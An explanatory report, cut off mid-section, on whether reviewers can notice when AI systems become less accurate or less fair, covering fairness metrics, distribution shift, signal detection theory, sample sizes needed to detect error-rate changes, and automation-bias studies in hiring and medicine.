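# Can people tell when an AI system has become less accurate or less fair?

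## What does it mean for an AI system to become less accurate or less fair?

Organisations use AI systems to score job applicants, read medical scans and answer customers, and they commonly rely on people to notice when the results go wrong. Those people may be hiring managers, radiologists, ordinary users or the applicants whom a system turned down. Researchers who study human oversight draw on psychology, computer science and law to examine how often people notice that a system has got worse and how often they report a decline that never happened. In this report, a reviewer is any person who checks a system's outputs, whether as part of a job or as a user. Degradation is a fall in a system's accuracy or fairness from a stated earlier level.

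*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a system for scoring recorded job interviews as a worked example. Applicants film themselves answering questions, one module transcribes their answers, and a second module, trained on the responses of 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score between 0 and 100 per cent. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite. Suppose an employer buys such a system after it does well in tests, with few mistakes and no worrying gap between groups. A year later, the manager gets the impression that more weak candidates are reaching the interview room, and a colleague remarks that she hardly meets anyone with a foreign accent any more.

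Either of them could be right. The old test cannot settle the matter because it measured last year's system on last year's applicants. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) warns that after a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that people had judged accurate and fair may perform poorly, and fairness tests from before deployment can quickly become obsolete. It adds that the feedback that would reveal the problem often comes late.

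### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

To judge whether an AI system's output is wrong, people compare it with the ground truth, which is the correct answer. The ground truth is fairly easy to establish for a spam filter, because people roughly agree on which messages are spam. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains that it is harder to establish in hiring, where a good employee could be the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so arrive late more often, judging employees by punctuality puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

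He also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants and trained it on earlier admission files. The people who made those earlier decisions had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. Anyone who checked the program against the old decisions would have found it accurate. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* therefore urges caution about treating as ground truth the ratings and labels in hiring data, many of which have a doubtful connection to later job performance.

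Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match the ground truth an organisation has chosen. Outputs that don't match are either false positives or false negatives. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom the system accepts, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.

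A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of a hiring system's errors are unqualified people accepted and how many are qualified people rejected. This matters for monitoring because wrongful rejections are harder to notice. An unqualified person who gets the job will probably show it within months, but the employer usually never finds out that a rejected applicant was qualified, because that person goes to work somewhere else.

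### Why "less fair" needs a named measure

Group fairness means that a chosen rate is equal across groups, so whether a system counts as fair can depend on which rate is chosen. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. In both groups, the system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. Those rates are equal, but the system accepts 45% of all applicants in group A and 31% in group B.

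| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 7 |
| Selected in total | 45 | 31 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |

Someone who compares the two groups' error rates will find nothing wrong, but the system selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B, a ratio of 0.69. Under the 80% rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 usually indicates a legally significant disadvantage. An interviewer who meets only the selected candidates might well conclude that the system is too lenient with group B, because more than one in five of its selected candidates are unqualified, compared with about one in nine from group A. The system is slightly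 more accurate for group B than for group A.

Even when fairness is measured only by selection rates, the rates can be compared by their difference or by their ratio. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* points out that the difference can look negligible when both rates are small. If 1% of one group is selected and 0.1% of another, the gap is less than one percentage point, but members of the first group are ten times as likely to be selected.

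These discrepancies come from the base rate, which *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) defines as the fraction of people whose true outcome is positive. Here that means the fraction who are qualified. Write it as p. The share of selected people who are qualified is then

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)),

which gives 0.40/0.45 for group A and 0.24/0.31 for group B. With the error rates held fixed, the result rises and falls with p, so unequal base rates force it apart.

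Nor can the employer tune the problem away. To select 45 people from group B as well, the system would have to accept at least 15 unqualified ones, even if it found all 30 of the qualified. That is a false-positive rate of 21%, against 10% in group A. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result: when base rates differ and the system cannot separate the two kinds of people perfectly, equal error rates and equal accuracy among those selected cannot both hold. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) sums up a wider set of proofs, in which equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict pair by pair. (Calibration means that a given score stands for the same likelihood of the outcome in every group.)

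The best-known dispute over how to measure fairness concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it answered that calibration was the proper standard and that its scores met it. Both sides could be right about the numbers, but they disagreed about which number measures fairness. That question is still open, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), by a philosopher, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. So another person can check a reviewer's report that a system has become less fair only if the report includes a rate and an earlier value of that rate.

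Individual fairness means treating people alike when they are alike in what matters to the decision. A system can fail to do this even when every group rate is equal. For example, the ten qualified people in group A whom the system rejects might all have bad microphones. Gaube and colleagues list poor audio as a known weakness of their example system because it causes errors in the transcript, and these errors are worse for applicants whose first language is not English.

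Researchers can test for such failures by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) does this for a hiring pipeline built on language models. The researchers changed the demographic cues in a résumé, kept the content largely the same, and measured whether the generated summary or the résumé's ranking changed. Employers rarely have such closely matched résumés, since real applicants differ in many ways at once. Hiring research has also mostly neglected individual fairness. The 2023 hiring survey found only one article on it and recommended more, because individual measures can reveal problems that group figures hide.

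### Did the system change, or did the world?

The manager's suspicion could have two different causes. One is a change in the system itself. The vendor may have updated the transcription module, someone may have raised the score an applicant needs for an invitation, or a fault in the serving (the machinery that runs the model and delivers its outputs) may be cutting off the last minute of every recording. Any of these could happen without a change in the applicants. Moving the score threshold alone can alter both accuracy and fairness, even if the model stays the same.

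The other cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that this shift compromises both a system's performance and its fairness guarantees. But accuracy and fairness do not always decline together. *Retiring Adult* (2021) tested models on tasks from American census surveys and found that accuracy dropped over time on most tasks, while one measure of the gap between groups stayed about constant. By contrast, *Context matters for fairness* (2022) found that models moved from one context to another lost more accuracy for some subgroups than for others.

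The literature distinguishes kinds of shift by which part of the data moves. Let X be the input, such as an interview recording, and Y the correct answer, such as "qualified". Following the definitions in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025):

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the link from input to correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same, as when a vision model that learned from daytime images has to work at night (the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025)).
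- Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each answer, P(X|Y), stay the same, as when a rival firm closes and the share of qualified applicants jumps.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), while the inputs stay the same, as when the job comes to require a skill that it did not require last year.

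Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what the model is meant to estimate. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds that it can occur when people define the classes relative to a frame of reference. "Qualified" is one such class.

Label shift puts the manager in an awkward position. Suppose that in the year of purchase 50 of the 100 applicants in each group were qualified, and the system selected 45 from each group. The next year, 50 are still qualified in group A but only 30 in group B. Qualified and unqualified applicants each look the same as before, so the system still accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. Selections from group B fall from 45 to 31. Across both groups, the unqualified share of those selected rises from 10 in 90 to 12 in 76, or from one in nine to about one in six.

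So the manager is right that more weak candidates are getting through. The colleague, who thought one group had nearly vanished, has exaggerated a real fall. Both changes happened while the system's error rates stayed the same.

If the system normally returns the same score for the same input, the employer can distinguish the two causes fairly easily by running last year's recordings through it again and checking whether the score an applicant needs for an invitation is still the same. If the scores or that threshold differ, something in the system changed. If both match, it is more likely that the applicants, the job or the manager's own standard changed, or that the manager happened to meet a run of weak candidates.

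### What there is to notice, and who might notice it

People who talk about "catching AI errors" tend to run together three tasks that call for different information.

To notice one bad output, a person needs that output and a standard to judge it by. The manager, for example, reads a score of 30%, watches the recording, and thinks the applicant was excellent. To notice that an error rate has changed, a person needs many outputs from two periods, with a ground truth for both. If the error rate rises from 14% to 20%, someone who checks ten outputs from each period will find on average 1.4 mistakes before the change and 2 after it, which is weak evidence of a change. To notice a difference between groups, a person needs outputs sorted by group, and often a ground truth as well, because each rejection may look defensible even when the overall pattern does not. Employers may not be able to sort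 outputs this way, because privacy law restricts what they can record about ethnicity or religion.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) likewise distinguish inaccurate outputs from unfair ones in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues assign the separate tasks to different people. The hiring manager judges whether the score is usable for this applicant, using a tool that shows audio quality and transcription errors. A technician monitors benchmarks and fairness metrics for the system as a whole. Compliance officers decide whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness. When the researchers filled in their own template for this case, they found a risk that two people would formally share a responsibility but neither would act on it.

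The manager in this example is a case reviewer, someone whose job includes checking outputs one after another. A domain expert, such as a senior radiologist who audits a sample of diagnoses, knows the subject better but usually sees fewer cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures rather than in the field itself. A developer's tester is closer to an oversight expert and can compare versions of a system, which hardly anyone else can do. Users see only their own requests and rarely track how often the system is right. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a radiologist may use a diagnostic tool, correct it and report its odd patterns.

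People affected by a decision may suspect that it was unfair or inaccurate, as in a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools had repeatedly rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, said that some rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a minimum requirement. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge let most of the claims go forward on 22 June 2026. They remain allegations, and Workday denies them, saying that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

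Whatever the court finds, the two complaints differ in what the complainant could know. Hughes can judge better than any reviewer whether she meets a requirement, so she may have the best evidence available on whether a single output about her is wrong. Mobley claims a difference between groups, which he cannot establish from his own rejections, however many, without the results of other applicants.

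The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Critics doubt that people can do this. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the Act's approach "empirically naïve" and cites evidence that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones. A critic in The Parliament Magazine objects that the Act assumes oversight is effective when it should require a test of it. The Act's phrase covers a single wrong score, a rise in the error rate and a gap between groups, and evidence that people are bad at detecting one of these does not settle how well they detect the others.

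## How is a reviewer's ability to spot bad outputs measured, and how many outputs reveal a decline?

Suppose the hiring manager flags 13 of every 100 scores as wrong. She may be flagging the wrong 13, so measuring her ability to spot errors requires comparing her flags with the ground truth and counting how many bad scores she catches and how many good ones she flags by mistake. Psychologists have a standard method for this, called signal detection theory. The textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives radar and hearing tests as its literal uses, in which an operator has to decide whether a signal is present. A reviewer of an AI system makes the same kind of decision, with a bad output as the signal.

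### Four outcomes and two rates

If an output is bad, the reviewer can flag it (a hit) or let it pass (a miss). If it is good, she can flag it (a false alarm) or let it pass (a correct rejection). Say that the manager checks 1,000 scores and 50 of them are bad, an error rate of 5%:

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 hits | 95 false alarms | 130 |
| Let pass | 15 misses | 855 correct rejections | 870 |
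| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outputs the reviewer flags, here 35/50, or 0.70. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs she flags, here 95/950, or 0.10.

Her verdict is right for 890 of the 1,000 scores. Someone who never flagged anything would be right for 950, so when errors are rare, the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill.

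The manager catches most of the errors, but only 35 of her 130 flags, about 27%, point to a real one. With an error rate of e, the share of flags that are correct is

eH / (eH + (1 − e)F).

When 5% of the AI system's outputs are wrong, nearly three in four of the reviewer's error reports are mistaken, and a technician who follows them up may well conclude that she can't spot errors. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the share of her reports that are correct rises to 44%, although she is no better at spotting errors than before.

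### Sensitivity and the criterion

H and F both rise when a reviewer becomes readier to flag outputs, so neither measures skill by itself. Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to flag by modeling how wrong each output looks to the reviewer. Bad outputs look worse on average, but some good outputs look worse than some bad ones. In the usual model, the reviewer's impressions of good and bad outputs follow two normal curves of equal width, and the reviewer flags whatever looks worse than a certain threshold.

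Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The calculation uses the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. For the manager,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81.

A reviewer who flags at random has equal H and F, and so a d′ of zero. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.)

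The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before she flags an output:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −½(0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38.

A criterion of zero puts the threshold halfway between the two peaks. The manager's criterion is positive, so she leans somewhat toward accepting the system's outputs.

A colleague with H = 0.90 and F = 0.30 has the same d′ of 1.81, but a criterion of −0.38. On a test set in which half the outputs were bad, both reviewers would get 80% right. At a 5% error rate, though, the colleague would catch 45 of the 50 bad outputs and flag 330 of the 1,000 outputs in total, while the manager would flag 130. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations of tools that help people decide usually measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, neither of which shows whether the tool has changed how much evidence people require.

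Under the model, the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If 5% of outputs are bad, a reviewer with the manager's sensitivity would make the fewest mistakes by setting c at about 1.63. She would then flag fewer than 1% of good outputs but catch only 23% of bad ones. The manager's criterion of 0.38 makes sense if missing a bad output is about ten times as serious as flagging a good one.

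### What should help, and what only changes how much people flag

Langer and colleagues propose applying this theory to human oversight of AI, with "error" covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect either the reviewer's sensitivity or her response bias, their term for what the criterion measures.

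In the hiring example, sensitivity should rise with anything that makes bad scores look more different from good ones, such as a display of transcription errors, a clearer recording or better knowledge of the job. The criterion should shift with the consequences of flagging. The manager will want more evidence if every flag means twenty minutes of paperwork, and she may want less after a newspaper story about biased hiring software. A warning to "watch out for mistakes" could therefore double the number of flags without making her any better at telling bad scores from good ones.

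An employer who wants to know whether training works has to measure both H and F before and after it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the overseer has been trained and has a stop button. In an empirical test, people would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they caught its bad outputs. Langer and colleagues concede that such tests take a lot of expertise and money, and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

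Measuring H at work is also slow. At ten cases a week and a 5% error rate, the manager sees one bad output every two weeks on average, so she would need almost two years to see the 50 in the table. Experimenters avoid this wait by planting errors.

### Why unfair outputs are harder to score

A reviewer's flags for inaccuracy are straightforward to score once there is a ground truth. Scoring flags for unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first, as Langer and colleagues explain, and the same flag can be a hit or a false alarm depending on the standard.

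The choice of fairness standard can greatly change a reviewer's measured skill. Suppose she flags 20 of 100 rejections as unfair. Under one standard, 10 of the 100 are unfair and she flagged 8 of those. Her hit rate is 80%, her false-alarm rate is 12/90, or 13%, and her d′ is about 1.95, which makes her look capable. Under a second standard, 30 are unfair and she flagged 9 of them. With the same 20 flags, her hit rate is now 30%, her false-alarm rate is 11/70, or 16%, and her d′ is about 0.48, which makes her look close to guessing.

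An employer could make its reviewers look as good or as bad as it liked if it chose the standard after seeing which outputs they had flagged. The 2025 paper on compliance testing raises the related question of whether regulators should count a fairness-monitoring tool as successful if it detects only one type of violation.

### From one bad output to a change in the rate

So far the manager has only had to judge single outputs. Noticing degradation takes many outputs, even for someone who judges each one perfectly.

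Suppose the system's error rate has long been 5% and may now have risen to 10%. A statistician would usually fix two risks in advance. If nothing has changed, the test should raise an alarm no more than 5% of the time. If the rate really has doubled, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time. With an old rate of p₀ and a new rate of p₁, the number of outputs needed is about

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

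The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10, n comes to 150. On average, that many outputs would contain seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one. A reviewer who checks ten cases a week would need 15 weeks to check 150 outputs, assuming she scores every one correctly.

The real manager has only her flags to go by. Her flag rate is

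q = eH + (1 − e)F.

At a 5% error rate, she flags 0.035 + 0.095, or 13%, of outputs. At 10%, she flags 0.07 + 0.09, or 16%. Her flag rate rises by only H − F, here 0.6, times as much as the error rate, so when errors double from 5% to 10%, she flags only three more outputs in every hundred. Her false alarms also add random variation unrelated to the system's errors. With p₀ = 0.13 and p₁ = 0.16 in the same formula, n rises to 826 outputs, which take her 83 weeks, or about 19 months, to review.

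Both figures assume that somebody already knows the old rate exactly. If the employer has to estimate it from an equally large sample of earlier outputs, the numbers roughly double for each period:

| | Scored perfectly | Flagged by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after | 5% and 10% | 13% and 16% |
| Outputs needed, old rate known | 150 | 826 |
| At ten cases a week | 15 weeks | 83 weeks |
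| Outputs needed from each period, old rate estimated | 343 | 1,703 |
| At ten cases a week, for each period | 35 weeks | 171 weeks |

The calculation also requires errors in different outputs to be independent and the manager to test only once, at the end. If she checks the running total every Friday and raises an alarm the first time it seems high, her chance of raising a false alarm will be much higher than 5%.

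A bigger decline takes fewer outputs to find. If the error rate rises from 5% to 30%, her flag rate rises from 13% to 28%, and about 39 outputs are enough. Ten managers who check ten cases each and pool their flags could find even the smaller change in about eight weeks, if they all flag at similar rates. Finding a change in the gap between two groups takes even more outputs, because each group supplies only some of the cases.

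### When the reviewer has changed and the system hasn't

Suppose that after 826 outputs the manager's flag rate really has risen from 13% to 16%. The system could have got worse, or she could be flagging more correct outputs. If the error rate is still 5% but her false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to about 13%, she will also flag 16%.

A small shift in her criterion can cause this. If it falls from 0.38 to 0.23 while her sensitivity stays the same, her false-alarm rate becomes 13% and her hit rate 75%, which again gives a flag rate of 16%. Reading about another firm's faulty software or having a few bad interviews might be enough to shift it. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only make it more certain that her flag rate has risen.

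A shift in the other direction can hide a real decline. If the system's error rate doubles to 10% while her criterion rises from 0.38 to about 0.55, perhaps because she has grown used to the system, she will catch 64% of bad outputs and flag 7% of good ones, so her overall flag rate will stay at 13%.

These cases differ in the share of her flags that are correct. If the flag rate reaches 16% because the system has got worse, about 44% of her flags are correct, compared with about 23% if it reaches 16% because her criterion has loosened. Checking about 30 flags against the ground truth would usually distinguish the two cases, though in hiring that means establishing whether 30 applicants were qualified.

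### Do people notice when a system's accuracy changes?

These calculations show what a careful record-keeper could detect. Most people keep no records and rely on an impression, so experiments have to measure how well they do. The results depend heavily on whether anyone tells them the right answers.

Judging a model's accuracy is easiest when users are shown the figure itself. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people in the United States predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates, each time with a model's prediction to consult. Some read beforehand that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in tests. Halfway through, everyone saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. The stated test accuracy affected how often people followed the model, but less so after they saw these results.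 In a second experiment, where the model's accuracy was shown halfway through as only 55%, the stated test accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards.

People revise their trust when someone shows them that a system is doing worse than promised. But participants got no feedback on individual predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have noticed the shortfall unaided.

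Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed experiments that come closer to testing whether people notice a change in reliability. Students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each decision, they learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be right. The adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions and then recovered. On average, the estimates of the 240 students in the analysis followed such changes, but they lagged behind and never fully reached the true value. The most recent outcomes had a large effect on the estimates.

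This reliance on recent outcomes helps with large changes and gets in the way of small ones. One of the models that the researchers tested, the delta rule, shows why. After each outcome, a person moves her estimate by a fixed fraction, α, of the distance between it and the outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α(outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Take α = 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration. A single error then pulls an estimate of 95% down to 85.5%. In the long run, the estimate varies at random as much as an average of the last 19 outcomes would. By the sample-size formula above, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% takes about 20 scored outputs to detect, so such a person has a fair chance of noticing it. A fall from 95% to 90% takes 150. She would be unlikely to notice that one reliably however long she went on, because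 the older outcomes fade from her estimate as fast as new ones arrive.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) adds that people can learn how well a system's confidence scores indicate whether it is right. Over repeated trials, participants got better at judging when the AI was right, even when the researchers had inverted the scores so that high confidence went with mistakes.

Hiring managers don't learn the correct answer after every decision. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a given answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time ("helpful") or the wrong one every time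 ("unhelpful"). The first two experiments also included a version that argued for the right answer half the time. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer in that conversation.

| | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct answers shown | 95% | 61% |
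| Experiment 2, no answers shown | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no answers shown | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test, because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Its final question was also harder to get wrong, because each student had already answered it correctly and with great confidence, although the model argued for the wrong answer. Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had misled them four times, but the model's record made no significant difference to how much the other students relied on it.

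The students without feedback had some awareness of the errors. Asked in the second experiment to rate on a seven-point scale how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the helpful model 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. Students in the first experiment, who received feedback, gave 3.0 and 5.6. Jones and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may have been faintly aware of the errors, but not enough to change what they did.

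The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how well people spot a single bad output. Across the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the model in their first conversation, before it had any record, gave in 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. If rejecting its answer counts as a flag, H is 43% and F is 16%, which gives a d′ of about 0.82. A reviewer with those rates would need almost 5,000 outputs to detect a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%, which would take more than nine years at ten a week. This estimate comes from questions on which the students felt sure of themselves. On the final questions of those two experiments, where they were least confident, they gave in about as often to false answers as to true ones. However, the model's messages were meant to persuade them, unlike a hiring score.

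Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how good an adviser is, which is slightly different from noticing that one is getting worse, because the model's accuracy stayed constant over the first four conversations. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system that logs a person's trust alongside an estimate of how trustworthy the machine is, recorded a "largely absent human-side response to machine-side degradation". The log covers only 144 steps, so this is weak evidence by itself.

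In the most direct test, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also didn't match the recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. The procedure never revealed the correct diagnosis.

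Afterwards, six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned a decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported one. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The physicians' accuracy with the system's help dropped from 81% to 58%. All the advice in the last ten cases was wrong, so the 58% is also the share of bad outputs they rejected.

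Half of the physicians recorded their own verdict before they saw the system's. Someone who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly unaided would disagree with such a system about 2.6 times in the first ten cases, 4.4 times in the next ten, five times in the third set and eight times in the last, so these physicians should have noticed more disagreements as the system got worse. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and they became less confident in their own first verdicts over time, although those verdicts were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Recording a verdict first was meant to keep physicians thinking independently, but it didn't improve their accuracy overall. In the last ten cases, those who did so were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who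 saw the advice first.

The study took place in a laboratory, where the system declined much more steeply than most systems would and physicians lacked the other information they normally have about a patient. It also had no comparison group whose system stayed reliable, so we don't know how many physicians would have reported a decline when there was none. Without that number, their sensitivity can't be calculated, because the 37.5% is in effect only a hit rate for noticing a decline.

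## Why do reviewers miss errors they could have caught?

In the last ten cases of the heart-sound experiment, all of the system's verdicts were wrong, yet physicians accepted 42% of them. The physicians could have caught these errors because they had the recordings and the training to judge them. Reviewers cannot catch some other errors, such as a false statement about an applicant whose file they never see. Reviewers miss errors they could have caught for several reasons, and the clearest numbers are on automation bias.

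### When the machine answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of mistake that result from it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Anchoring can cause similar mistakes even when a person does check, because she starts from the machine's answer and doesn't adjust it enough.

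Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

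When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and even the very experienced only 46%. Some of these errors may have been the radiologists' own rather than the result of following the system. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that they never read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images with wrong suggestions they would have misjudged unaided.

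*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that does include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the last result is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, especially given the mammography figures.

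Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a much larger experiment on a system with a systematic fault. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The table compares the results of the two larger studies and, for Jabbour and colleagues, includes the reported changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

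| | Accuracy alone | With correct or standard AI | With wrong or biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | not tested | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with explanations | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |

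The falls aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the scoring differ. The clinicians also had symptoms, laboratory results and an examination besides the X-ray, which may have protected them somewhat. Without explanations, the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while the standard model raised it by only 2.9. On those figures, a hospital would be worse off with the AI if that sort of bias affected more than about one case in five.

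Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this could have rejected the prediction. On average, though, explanations reduced the damage by only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment gives no good evidence of one. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. In this case, that meant recognising the highlighted feature as bone density and realising that it has little to do with pneumonia.

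Reviewers seem to miss errors partly because they look less carefully once the AI has answered. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) likewise found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction.

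But the fact-checkers also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. So people can check too little and still trust an AI less than its accuracy warrants. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical targets their trust and may not make them put in more effort. But in a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), people who corrected AI suggestions in an annotation task detected errors better if they were sceptical of AI, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, though, so sceptics may have differed in other ways.

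### Rare errors and long watches

In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Most reviewers at work see errors much less often, since an employer would be unlikely to keep a system that inaccurate. Rarer errors are harder to catch, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation, because a reviewer's best criterion rises as bad outputs become rarer. If the hiring manager, whose sensitivity is 1.81, wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible, her best criterion is the log of the odds that an output is good, divided by d′:

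c = ln[(1 − e)/e] / d′.

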